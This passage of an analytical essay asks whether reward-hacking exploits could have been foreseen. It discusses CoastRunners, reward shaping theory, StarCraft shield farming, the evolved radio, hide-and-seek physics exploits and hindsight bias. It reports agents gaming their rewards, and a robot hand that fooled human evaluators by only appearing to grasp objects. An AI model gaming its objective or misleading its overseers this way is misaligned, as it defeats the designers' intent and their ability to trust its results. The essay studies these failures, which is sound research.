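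The lagoon works in much the same way. In both cases the agent can return to where it was, collect the same reward again, and keep what it has already earned. Klassen gave his class on 24 November 2016, less than four weeks before OpenAI published its post, so teachers were already using the bicycle as a standard warning when the boat was, at most, a recent discovery.

Other versions of the warning were less useful. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, also lecture slides, describes a bicycle that circles for a different reason. Its designer rewards it for staying upright, and turning towards the goal risks a fall, so the agent keeps circling to collect the balancing reward. A student who learned this version might conclude that the designer had only set one reward too high. Parr's other example is closer to the boat. A football robot rewarded for reaching the ball "vibrates" against it, touching it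 repeatedly without trying to score.

### Which extra rewards are safe

Klassen's class was about a theorem from the year after the bicycle paper. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Let *R* be the original reward, and let *F*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) be the extra reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in situation *s*′. The extra reward is safe if some function Φ, called a potential, assigns a number to every situation in such a way that

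*F*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent waits for it. If *F* has this form, *R* + *F* and *R* have the same best policies in every environment. For any other *F*, there is some environment in which adding it changes the best policy.

To see why a loop earns nothing, take γ = 1, so that the extra reward is just the change in potential. An agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A collects

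[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel however long the loop is and however often the agent goes round it. With γ below 1, a single lap may not add up to exactly zero, but the potentials still cancel over the agent's whole future, leaving only −Φ(start) plus a term that shrinks towards zero whatever the agent does. Every policy that starts from the same place therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking can't change.

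Extra rewards can be safe when they are derived from a potential, because adding them doesn't change how the reward ranks policies. This is one of the exceptions to the theorem of Skalse and colleagues.

Klassen illustrates the theorem with a short track on which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now has a reward of 2 and a step back still has a reward of −1, so an agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. If nothing limits the length of the run, this eventually beats going to the goal. Now suppose that the designer instead adds the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step along the track. A step forward still has a reward of 2, but a step back has a reward of −4. Going forward and back now loses 2, the same as before the designer added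 anything. For the bicycle, the obvious potential is the distance to the goal with a minus sign, which adds reward for each metre gained and subtracts it for each metre lost.

Researchers already knew about all of this. The chapter *Reward Shaping* traces the safe half of the theorem to work by Porteus in 1975. In 1999, Ng and colleagues called the failures that the theorem explains "well-known 'bugs'". Parr told his students that everybody changed how they do shaping after that paper.

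### Does the theorem apply to a game's score?

The theorem doesn't apply directly, because it compares a reward with the same reward plus something extra. OpenAI's team added nothing to the score, which was the agent's only reward.

To apply the test, we supply the missing *R*, a prize for finishing the race, which is what the team wanted. The points for targets are *F*. After the boat circles the lagoon once and the three targets reappear, it is in the same situation as before but has gained three targets' worth of points. No potential can produce this gain, because a round trip would have to add zero points. The score therefore fails the test, and a reviewer could have worked that out just from knowing that the targets come back.

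A failed test is only a warning because, as the notes *Inverse RL* point out, the second half of the theorem assumes that one can pick the environment freely. The theorem guarantees that the loophole will matter in some environment, but CoastRunners might not have been one of them. If the three targets in the lagoon had been far apart, racing might still have scored the most points.

The score would still have failed the test if the targets had stayed down for good. A potential has to give the same total for every route from start to finish, but a boat that zigzagged to hit every target would have finished with more points than one that went straight for the finish line. This version of the game would have encouraged detours, although the boat could not have earned more points by repeating them.

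To pass, the reward would have needed to measure how far along the course the boat was. The team used the game's built-in score instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes this as the standard convention at the time for training agents on games. (It calls CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI's own account links it to Universe, the company's software for training and measuring agents.) Someone who designs a reward from scratch has to think about what each part of it will encourage. That step is easier to skip when the game comes with a score and millions of people already understand scores.

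### Looping against finishing

Circling beats racing only if it earns points faster. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that each target is worth 100 points, that a race takes two minutes and passes 20 targets, and that a new race starts as soon as the last one ends. A boat that races earns 2,000 points in two minutes, or 1,000 a minute. Suppose also that a lap of the lagoon takes 12 seconds and that all three targets reappear in time for the next lap. A boat that circles earns 300 points a lap at five laps a minute, or 1,500 a minute.

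If the targets took 18 seconds to come back, the two boats would earn the same, and with any longer delay the racing boat would earn more. The designer could also add a bonus for finishing. Circling earns 3,000 points in the time it takes to race once, so the bonus would have to be more than 1,000 points.

These answers change if the game stops at the finish line. Suppose a run lasts four minutes unless the boat finishes sooner. The racing boat stops earning at 2,000 points, while the circling boat goes on to 6,000, so the bonus now has to be more than 4,000 points for racing to score higher. Even if the targets took 30 seconds to return, circling would earn 2,400 points and still outscore racing.

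Nobody could derive these results from the rule "100 points for each target". Dharna and colleagues conclude from the boat that one must consider "the environment in its entirety" as well as the reward function. They doubt that the agent would have learned to circle on a track with no lagoon or with the targets in slightly different places.

The first half of that conclusion seems right to me insofar as the same rule is harmless in one game and disastrous in another.

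The second half requires more than a reviewer of this game would have needed. He would have needed to know that the targets reappear and how soon, that three of them are close enough together for a boat to circle, and how many points a full race earns, for comparison. He could have learned whether and how soon targets reappear by hitting one, turning the boat round and waiting. He could have learned the rest by looking at the whole track and using a stopwatch.

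A reviewer who knew about the bicycle and had a copy of the game could probably have found the loop in an afternoon. By the standard of twenty exploits in a day, the loop was foreseeable, although no one foresaw it. The estimate of an afternoon may well be too low, because anyone who makes it today already knows the answer. The benchmark also covered racing games in general, and a team that spent an afternoon on each of them would have spent many afternoons to find one loop. Training the agent and watching it play revealed the same loop without a reviewer, and the only damage was inside the game.

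### Shields, flowers and water

The boat became one of the best-known stories in the field, but designers kept leaving the same kind of loophole. In 2019 Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues released the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of agents, each controlling one unit, fights small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. They rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's hit points or shields, but the shields of one faction, the Protoss, regenerate. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to hold off destroying Protoss units, let their shields recover, and then shoot the shields down again.

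The shaping theorem fits this case better than it fits the boat, because the designers had added a reward for damage to a task whose real aim was to win the battle. A suitable potential is the negative of the enemy's total remaining health and shields. Agents then gain 50 points for stripping 50 points from a shield, and lose them if they let the shield recover. The designers could have specified this correction before training anything.

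The NetHack Challenge of 2021 produced a similar result. In NetHack, a dungeon game, players win by fetching an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. Agents so rarely manage this that designers usually train them on the game's score instead. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

Whidden wanted his agent to explore the world of *Pokémon Red*, so he used a different sort of reward, one for seeing something new. The software saved shrunken screen images, compared the current screen with them, and gave a reward whenever it found no close match. This got the agent out of its starting room and into the first town, where it stopped exploring and stayed in one area with animated water and flowers and people walking about. The moving elements kept combining into screens that the software counted as new, so standing still earned more reward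 than walking to the next town.

Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after the television static that can trap a curious agent. Dharna and colleagues attribute the trap in the Pokémon case to a combination of three conditions: the agent was rewarded for novelty, the game contained random animations, and the agent saw the raw pixels. An agent that was told only "there are flowers here" would not have got stuck in that town, although they warn that it might find another source of noise at this higher level of description. Whidden solved the problem more simply by raising the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

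Both designers could have named the specific exploit with less effort than OpenAI's team could. Regenerating shields are a basic feature of the Protoss, and anyone who has started *Pokémon Red* has seen the town. The designers only had to connect these facts with a known type of exploit by asking whether each thing they rewarded could be rewarded again.

That question misses some exploits. In other early experiments with the same StarCraft challenge, the agents ran out of the area that the training software controlled. The game's built-in computer player then took over their units and fought quite well, and the agents collected the reward. No source of reward refilled here, so to foresee the exploit, a designer would have had to know how the training software and the game shared control of the units. Dharna and colleagues' advice to consider the entire environment is hard to shorten for exploits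 like this.

### Why publication did not prevent the repeats

After 1998, and certainly after 2016, designers could no longer fairly call this type of exploit unforeseeable. But the later designers weren't necessarily careless. A designer may know about the bicycle and the boat and still fail to think of shields, because both stories involve a vehicle going in circles and nothing in a StarCraft battle looks like that.

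Records of the case can leave out the specific loophole. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, lists the boat as *Incident 65* and classes it under "Specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match its designer's intentions. Its short description mentions only that the agent did not complete a video game in the intended way. Someone who read no further would learn that a reward had failed, but not that the targets came back.

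Checking in advance may also not have been worth the effort. Amodei and colleagues had said in June 2016 that designers of relatively simple systems can often fix such problems as they go, without much harm. Whidden lost some training time and changed one threshold. If an afternoon's review takes more effort than recovering from a failed run, a sensible designer will skip the review, even if it would have found the exploit. So the repeats are weak evidence about what designers could have foreseen, and this reasoning would not excuse a designer whose first failed run does serious damage.

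OpenAI's proposed remedies could open loopholes of their own. Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. They also suggested letting an agent learn from many similar games what a sensible reward looks like, but warned that an agent used to racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant where the stakes are higher. They gave no such example for human feedback. In 2017, Amodei and other researchers used human judgments of video clips to train a robot hand to grasp objects. Human feedback could have caught an agent circling in plain sight, but here it opened a different type of loophole. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers then added visual cues that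 made depth easier to judge.

Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers and researchers "have learned to expect that most reward functions have exploitable loopholes". They offer this as a reason not to blame the designer, and they recommend repeated testing and continued distrust of any new objective. They cite no survey, and their collection can't supply the evidence because it is a collection of surprises. Even if true, the statement is a general prediction like the help desk director's. It gives designers good reason to search for loopholes, but it is a poor excuse for overlooking a question already raised in the bicycle example.

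The published cases also don't show how often designers did ask that question. If Parr is right that the 1999 theorem changed everyone's practice, then many people have since written rewards that subtract whatever an agent gains by going around a loop, and their agents did not ride in circles, so there was no failure to report.

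## Exploits that used physics the designers had not considered

A reviewer could have found the boat's loop in CoastRunners by playing the game, because the boat used only what was in it. In 2002 Jon Bird of the University of Sussex and Paul Layzell of Hewlett-Packard described a circuit that relied on computers elsewhere in the laboratory for its score. Of the well-documented exploits, this one probably has the strongest claim to being unforeseeable.

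### An oscillator without capacitors

Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that turns a steady power supply into a regular wave, without using capacitors. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it through a resistor at a known rate. But large capacitors are hard to build into a chip and add expense if placed outside it.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a board on which electronic switches could connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement. It had about 1,500 switches, according to Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*. A computer set the switches, measured the real circuit that resulted, gave it a score, and bred new settings from the best scorers. For any circuit with a frequency above 60 cycles a second, the score was

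score = *a* + *k* · (*L* / *H*) · (*T* − |*T* − *f*|)

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, *T* is the target of 25,000 cycles a second, and *k* is a constant. *L* and *H* are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The formula rewards a circuit for producing any output, for coming close to the target frequency, and for holding its frequency steady. Before multiplication by *k*, a circuit that averages 24,000 cycles a second with a ratio *L*/*H* of 0.9 gets 0.9 × 24,000 = 21,600, and a perfect circuit gets 25,000. The readings were 100 microseconds apart, so the test took two milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency.

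Layzell rewarded the strength of any output, even noise, to get the search started. In preliminary experiments he had rewarded only oscillation, but a random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so the search had nothing to improve on.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak (10 to 50 millivolts, against at least 100 for the real oscillators) and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, which happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to score well. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial. They led to an open switch whose resistance of at least 100 million ohms let the circuit respond to very faint signals.

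The evidence that the circuit acted as an aerial is stronger than the evidence that the radio waves came from nearby PCs. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and fell if that person was earthed, so the circuits responded to electrical influences without a wired connection. Bird and Layzell state as fact that the PCs were the source, but they report no trial with those PCs switched off.

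### What a reviewer could have read in the formula

An engineer looking for loopholes could have predicted from the formula, without seeing the laboratory, that some circuit would amplify a wave from outside instead of generating one. The formula gives points for amplified noise, checks steadiness for only two milliseconds, and does not depend on where a wave comes from.

Layzell had already thought of one such wave, the hum that British mains electricity leaves in nearby circuits as it alternates 50 times a second. He set the 60-cycle limit so that the measuring equipment wouldn't register this hum as oscillation. Below the limit, a circuit could still earn points for strength, but none for frequency. Layzell had foreseen and blocked one exploit but missed another of the same type. Dharna and colleagues write that the radio used physical properties, including electromagnetic interference,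 that a human programmer "would never have thought to model", but mains hum is electromagnetic interference, and Layzell had thought of it.

For the exploit to work, the PCs in the room also had to emit something that a circuit could turn into a signal near the target frequency, strong enough for the equipment to register, and the board had to contain tracks and switches that could form a receiver. A reviewer could have learned a little about the PCs' emissions by connecting a length of wire to an oscilloscope, but finding the receiver among the possible settings of 1,500 switches would have been much harder.

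A radio engineer's list of twenty possible exploits would probably have included "it amplifies interference from other equipment", though not the particular wiring that did so. That entry would have been enough to act on, because Layzell could have tested the best circuits in another room, or measured them for longer than two milliseconds, without knowing how any of them worked.

Rehearsal would have been less useful here than at the help desk, where a tester could let the program train on a copy of the system. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation contains only the influences on a circuit that the experimenter thought to include. If nobody puts radio waves into the simulation, no circuit in it will evolve into a radio. They also report that simulated versions of the real oscillators didn't oscillate, even when the simulation included all the stray capacitance they expected in the board.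 When they replaced the transistors in a real oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%.

The circuits that worked as Layzell intended are, if anything, harder to explain than the ones that exploited a loophole. Nobody could have described either design in advance, so being unable to predict a mechanism gives a designer very little evidence about whether it will be an exploit.

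### The warnings Layzell already had

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, described a circuit that relied on physical effects that its wiring diagram did not show. He evolved it on a 10-by-10 corner of a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a 1,000 Hz tone from a 10,000 Hz one. The circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task impossible. After two to three weeks and about 5,000 generations, it worked perfectly as far as he could see on an oscilloscope.

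Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Fixing some cells made the circuit worse even though they had no connected path to the output. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) adds that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in that laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip.

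Thompson's circuit did the task, and he wanted evolution to use the physics of the silicon freely, so it was not an exploit. But it showed that an evolved circuit may depend on things that nobody designed. Layzell knew this, because he and Thompson published an analysis of such circuits together in 1999. Bird and Layzell cite Thompson's result as grounds for attempting an oscillator without capacitors. Their project relied on the search finding physics that the designers had not specified.

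Some of Layzell's earlier circuits had used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a path to ground, and they stopped working when he unplugged it. So he already knew that equipment outside the board could become part of a circuit. The radio differed in that the PCs actively produced signals, which reached the circuit without a wire.

The type of exploit was already known, and the person who missed the new instance knew it best. Only the most detailed description, which specifies the particular tracks, switch and PCs involved, still seems impossible to predict without running the experiment.

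### Hide-and-seek after each repair

Designers can easily forget radio waves because nobody put them in the room on purpose. Designers of a simulated world should have an easier job, since it contains only what programmers put there.

In a project OpenAI published in 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders got a head start and earned reward for staying out of sight, while the seekers earned reward for finding them. The researchers hoped that competition would lead the agents to use the objects in inventive ways.

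The ground initially had no edge. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it indefinitely, so the seekers could never win. The researchers had expected a contest around the objects and had not allowed for a hider that left. They could have foreseen this without new information by asking how far away a hider could get, since they had built the ground themselves.

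The team responded by walling in the play area and penalizing agents that went far outside it. Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup in case the agents got through the new walls. If that is right, the team now expected that agents might pass through a wall, but did not consider that anything else might.

The agents then played much as the researchers had hoped, with hiders blocking doorways and seekers using ramps to climb over walls. But the hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, it went through the wall, and the seekers could no longer use it. The penalty didn't apply to this because it covered only agents that left the play area.

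Box surfing depended on a different oversight. By this stage the researchers knew that seekers would climb, and hiders could lock a ramp so that nobody could move it to their shelter. The seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, got on top of the box, and rode it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't standing on the ground. The researchers had access to that rule from the start, but to foresee the exploit, one of them would have had to ask what happens when an agent uses this force while standing on something that moves.

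I think a programmer could have answered that question in minutes but might have taken far longer to think of it. The ramp is a harder case because it depended on how MuJoCo, the physics engine that calculated motion and contact, handled one particular angle of collision. A reviewer could have predicted that objects might go through walls, but not where.

Both kinds of problem had appeared before 2019, and Lehman and colleagues published several cases in 2018. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to jump, and some did so by knocking two corners of their bodies together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air. Nick Cheney's simulated soft robots evolved to have only a few cells because the software used larger time steps for small robots. Between steps their lowest cells sank into the ground, the physics engine pushed them out, and the robots used the push to travel.

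The same collection includes a fix that failed much as OpenAI's did. Peter Krcah rewarded simulated creatures for the height their centre of gravity reached, hoping they would jump, but some grew into tall towers that stood still. He changed the measure to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Evolution then produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell over head first and swung its foot into the air. The new measure kept towers from scoring by standing motionless, but it still rewarded height gained from a long body rather than a jump.

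OpenAI wrote in its account of the project that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways. This would count as a general prediction about the team's next environment, but not as a forecast of these exploits, because the team published it after seeing them.

Baker's team could have looked up the rule about forces in its code, but designers can't read the rules this way when the simulator is a neural network. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate the video game *Doom* and trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or put out their fireballs as they formed. Moving that way has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber had no line of code that would have revealed this loophole, but they could still name its type. They explained that an agent trained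 against a learned model tends to seek out situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong.

### Walking without feet

In the cases so far, the designers failed to think of something, but the designers of two walking robots saw a surprising result and thought it was impossible.

Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) wanted a six-legged robot that could recover from a broken leg within two minutes. They first used simulated evolution to collect many different gaits, so that the damaged robot could try alternatives. As Lehman and colleagues explain, the search sorted gaits by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait for every combination of fractions. The team assumed that it would find no gait with all six fractions at zero, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The simulation ignored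 the first few tenths of a second, so the fractions were zero even though the robot started on its feet.

The team had already included "no foot touches the ground" in its grid of possibilities to search, but nobody had named a way of doing it.

Batra and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of measure for a simulated humanoid with two feet. The standard task ends a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time on robots that have fallen over. The researchers removed that rule to see which gaits would appear. They told Dharna and colleagues that a contact time of zero seemed to mean that the foot never touched the ground, "which does not make sense. Or so we thought." The robot immediately fell over and used its hips to push itself along, with its torso and hands in the air and both feet off the ground nearly all the time.

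By then the elbow-walking robot was nine years old, and Lehman and colleagues had retold its story and linked to a video. Both teams were looking for a wide variety of gaits, and both described a gait by how long each foot touched the ground. The later team should have learned from the earlier robot that zero foot contact means only that the robot is moving on some other part of its body. A humanoid has few other parts it can use, chiefly its hands, knees, hips and back. The height rule had ruled out most of them, so a good time to list them was when the team decided to remove the rule.

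A six-legged robot on its back still has six limbs to push with, while a fallen humanoid is in a much worse position. That difference could justify thinking that the trick was unlikely to transfer, but not that the result made no sense. Batra's team does not mention the earlier robot in the passage that Dharna and colleagues print, so it is unclear whether the team knew about it and dismissed it or had never heard of it.

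It is also doubtful that either gait was an exploit. Both teams asked for unusual ways of moving and got one, and a robot with broken legs might well need to walk on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues put the six-legged robot among legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, whereas Dharna and colleagues discuss both robots under exploits of weak environments. Both groups seem less interested in how the gaits are classified than in the fact that they were surprising.

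### How the stories were collected

Lehman and colleagues wanted to preserve and check stories that digital evolution researchers had until then mostly told one another at conferences and in their groups. They asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author.

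Dharna and colleagues published their sequel in August 2026, covering machine learning more widely. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are new accounts by the scientists involved. The other ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts, some with details the editors got from the researchers. The editors looked for surprises that came up while researchers were studying something else, and mostly left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

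An exploit could appear in either book only if the designers left the loophole open, the optimizer found it, somebody noticed and was surprised, and the editors liked the story. Loopholes that a designer foresaw and closed therefore do not appear. Layzell's protection against mains hum is a rare documented example of one, and it is on record only because he and Bird explained a number in their formula. Dharna and colleagues retell the story of the radio without mentioning the protection.

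For this reason we can't use the collections to estimate what share of exploits people foresee. Suppose two fields each have 1,000 loopholes, and designers close 900 before training in the first but only 100 in the second. That leaves 100 loopholes in the first field and 900 in the second. If optimizers find most of those, an editor could collect 26 good stories from either field, and every story would describe an exploit the designers had missed.

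Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report only the final, successful experiments, which hides the surprises along the way. This practice also hides precautions that worked. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised, but to estimate the share of exploits that were foreseen, the survey would also have to cover loopholes that researchers closed beforehand.

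Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for hindsight bias and to trust experimenters who say they were surprised. This is reasonable, but a sincere report of surprise shows only that the exploit was unforeseen. The radio could have surprised Layzell even though his own oscilloscope had given him a strong hint.

The collections are better evidence on narrower questions. A single good case can refute a claim of impossibility, as the elbow-walker did. Repeats are also informative, because selection can't make an old exploit type new. Once Sims's creatures had exploited faulty collisions, the type was known, so the collections give a minimum number of times that later designers missed it. They don't show how many others had heard of Sims's creatures and checked their collisions first.

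The selection may support a cautious inference about unpublished exploits. Editors who look for surprise should end up with cases that were harder to foresee than usual, so if a competent reviewer could have named the running hider or the footless humanoid in a day, he could probably have named many of the duller exploits too. But editors also want stories that fit in a few paragraphs, which favours exploits that are easy to describe and so perhaps easy to think of. A circuit that exploited an effect as obscure as the one in Thompson's chip might never have become an anecdote, because nobody could have explained what it did.

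## How knowing the exploit changes the judgment of whether it was foreseeable

Hindsight may have distorted the estimate that a reviewer could have found the CoastRunners loop in an afternoon, and the guess that a mail engineer would have thought of automatic replies. In fifty years of research, psychologists have mostly found that knowing an outcome makes it look more predictable than it was, although it sometimes makes a bad outcome look less predictable to the people responsible for it.

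### One war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. They then assigned a probability to each of four possible outcomes.

One group read only the passage. Fischhoff gave four other groups the same passage plus a sentence stating an outcome as fact, a different one for each group, so at least three of those groups read a false outcome.

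| Outcome | Average probability, students who read no ending | Average probability, students who read that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The war can have ended in only one way, but the probabilities that each of the four groups gave to the ending it had read add up to 170.6%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. Students rated the reported outcome as more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Most of the endings were false, so the students can't have been picking up real signs of how the events would turn out.

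The students also judged the evidence differently. On a seven-point scale, they rated the relevance of a sentence in the passage saying that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkas had won gave it 4.11. Similarly, a reader who knows about the boat probably sees the reappearance of targets as a warning, though it was one detail of the game among hundreds.

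In Experiment 2, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In Experiment 3, he asked students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and the guesses were 8.7 points too high. An investigator who asks what a competent engineer would have written down before the launch has much the same task as the students in Experiment 3.

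Learning from an outcome can be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkas won. If they win a fifth, the judge may properly raise his estimate of their chances from 50% to perhaps 60%. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticizes courts for not systematically treating outcomes as evidence of how likely they were beforehand.

If 19 out of 20 training runs end in the same exploit, the optimizer was very likely to find it, but the runs don't show that a person would have named it beforehand.

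### How large the effect is

Psychologists often measure an effect by *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and reported a correlation of 0.17, described there as small. That corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35, close to the 2004 estimate.

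Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Chen and colleagues repeated Experiment 2 in 2021 with 890 people and found a *d* of 0.60. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people judged how predictable the results of scientific studies were. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives a *d* of 0.40 for that replication, which had 608 participants.

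But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil. Across all their comparisons, the pooled *d* was only 0.12. The printed confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided and may contain an error. FORRT counts two failures against Chen's success. Both failed studies included the same added questions about depressive symptoms and reported their main result in nearly the same words, so they may come from the same data.

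In Fischhoff's data, reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it. An effect of that size would make an exploit that seemed 5% likely beforehand seem about 9% likely afterwards, so a very unlikely exploit still wouldn't look obvious. However, all the students, including those who weren't told what happened, saw a list of possible outcomes, which a designer looking for exploits doesn't have. Learning about an exploit supplies the missing idea, and it is much easier to agree that an idea is plausible than to have it. Experiments that provide a list may therefore understate how much hindsight affects judgments of whether an exploit was foreseeable.

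### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, separates three beliefs that people can hold in hindsight. People may misremember what they predicted ("I said it would happen"), believe that the event was inevitable ("It had to happen"), or believe that they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Roese and Vohs think each belief builds on the one before it, but admit that the evidence for this is sparse.

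After an exploit, a designer who says "I warned them about this" may be wrong without lying. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events on the trips were. Weeks or months later, the same people tried to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. Checking the designer's claim against a planning document dated before the exploit can catch this mistake.

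The team can test the claim that "any learner would have ended up doing that" by retraining several times from different random starting points and counting how often the exploit appears.

The claim that anyone could have seen the exploit coming is harder to check, because neither the old documents nor further training runs show what a person would have thought of if asked. That evidence can only come from people who don't know the exploit.

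### Floods and inventions

Two experiments on legal judgment come close to the question of whether designers should have foreseen an exploit. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people about precautions a city might take to protect a riverside property owner from floods. Some participants read the evidence in an administrative hearing and decided whether the city should act. Others read parallel evidence in a trial after a flood and decided whether the city should have acted.

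Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that only 24% of the people at the hearing, who were looking ahead, wanted the city to hire attendants for the coming winter, but 56.9% of the jurors, who were looking back, thought the city was negligent not to have hired them. The jurors included people whose instructions were meant to counteract hindsight.

The two settings differed in more than knowledge of the flood, because a trial also has a victim and someone to blame. Sympathy may therefore account for some of the 33-point gap. An inquiry into a harmful exploit has a victim and someone to blame too, so the comparison may still be realistic. It suggests that a reward function could pass an honest review before training and look negligent to equally honest reviewers afterwards.

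*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) tested whether knowing an invention makes it seem obvious by comparing people who had seen the solution to a technical problem with people who had not. Mandel concluded that hindsight distorts patent decisions more than it distorts other legal judgments. Instructions that described the bias and warned against it did not help. The larger effect fits the idea that hindsight matters more when people must think of the answer than when they only estimate its chances, but Mandel's result doesn't prove that this is the reason.

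People who thought an invention obvious in hindsight were more confident in that answer than people judging in foresight, according to a summary of Mandel's study by 271 Patent Blog (2006). Deliberating as a jury made no difference, and judges were as prone to hindsight bias as jurors. A panel investigating an exploit may therefore be confident and unanimous that it was obvious only because its members share the same bias.

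None of these experiments used a reward function, so applying their figures to exploits is an extrapolation. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size.

### Obvious to a person of ordinary skill

US patent law has a test for whether somebody could have thought of something. An inventor can patent an invention only if it would not have been obvious, at the time, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Courts look at what was already known in the field (the "prior art"), how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary practitioner was. They may also consider circumstances such as whether others had tried and failed to solve the same problem.

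Patent law's obviousness test is a usable model for exploits because it specifies a searcher and limits what that searcher knows. The result doesn't depend on whether the people involved thought of the answer, or whether a genius could have. For the help desk, the prior art includes the dolphin that tore up its trash and the old problem of mail programs answering each other. Foreseeing the exploit would have required combining the two, so the question is whether a person of ordinary skill, perhaps a mail engineer with a few years' experience, would have done so.

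A patent examiner has to judge whether an invention was obvious after having seen it. *That Invention Is Not Obvious*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, quotes the US examiners' manual, which describes judging obviousness as "necessarily a reconstruction based on hindsight reasoning". The manual allows this as long as the examiner uses only what people of ordinary skill knew at the time, and nothing he could have learned only from the application. By the same rule, an investigator of an exploit would exclude anything that could have been learned only from the incident report. He could assume that a reviewer of CoastRunners knew about the 1998 bicycle, but not that the reviewer would have checked the lagoon first.

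An article on Mondaq objects that the Patent Office seems to expect examiners to avoid hindsight bias just by being aware of it. It is hard to believe that awareness is enough, because warning people about the bias did not work in Mandel's study.

The parties' interests are similar too. A patent applicant benefits if his invention is judged hard to think of, and a designer whose system has gone wrong benefits if the exploit is. The applicant's competitors and the designer's critics would both prefer a judgment of "obvious".

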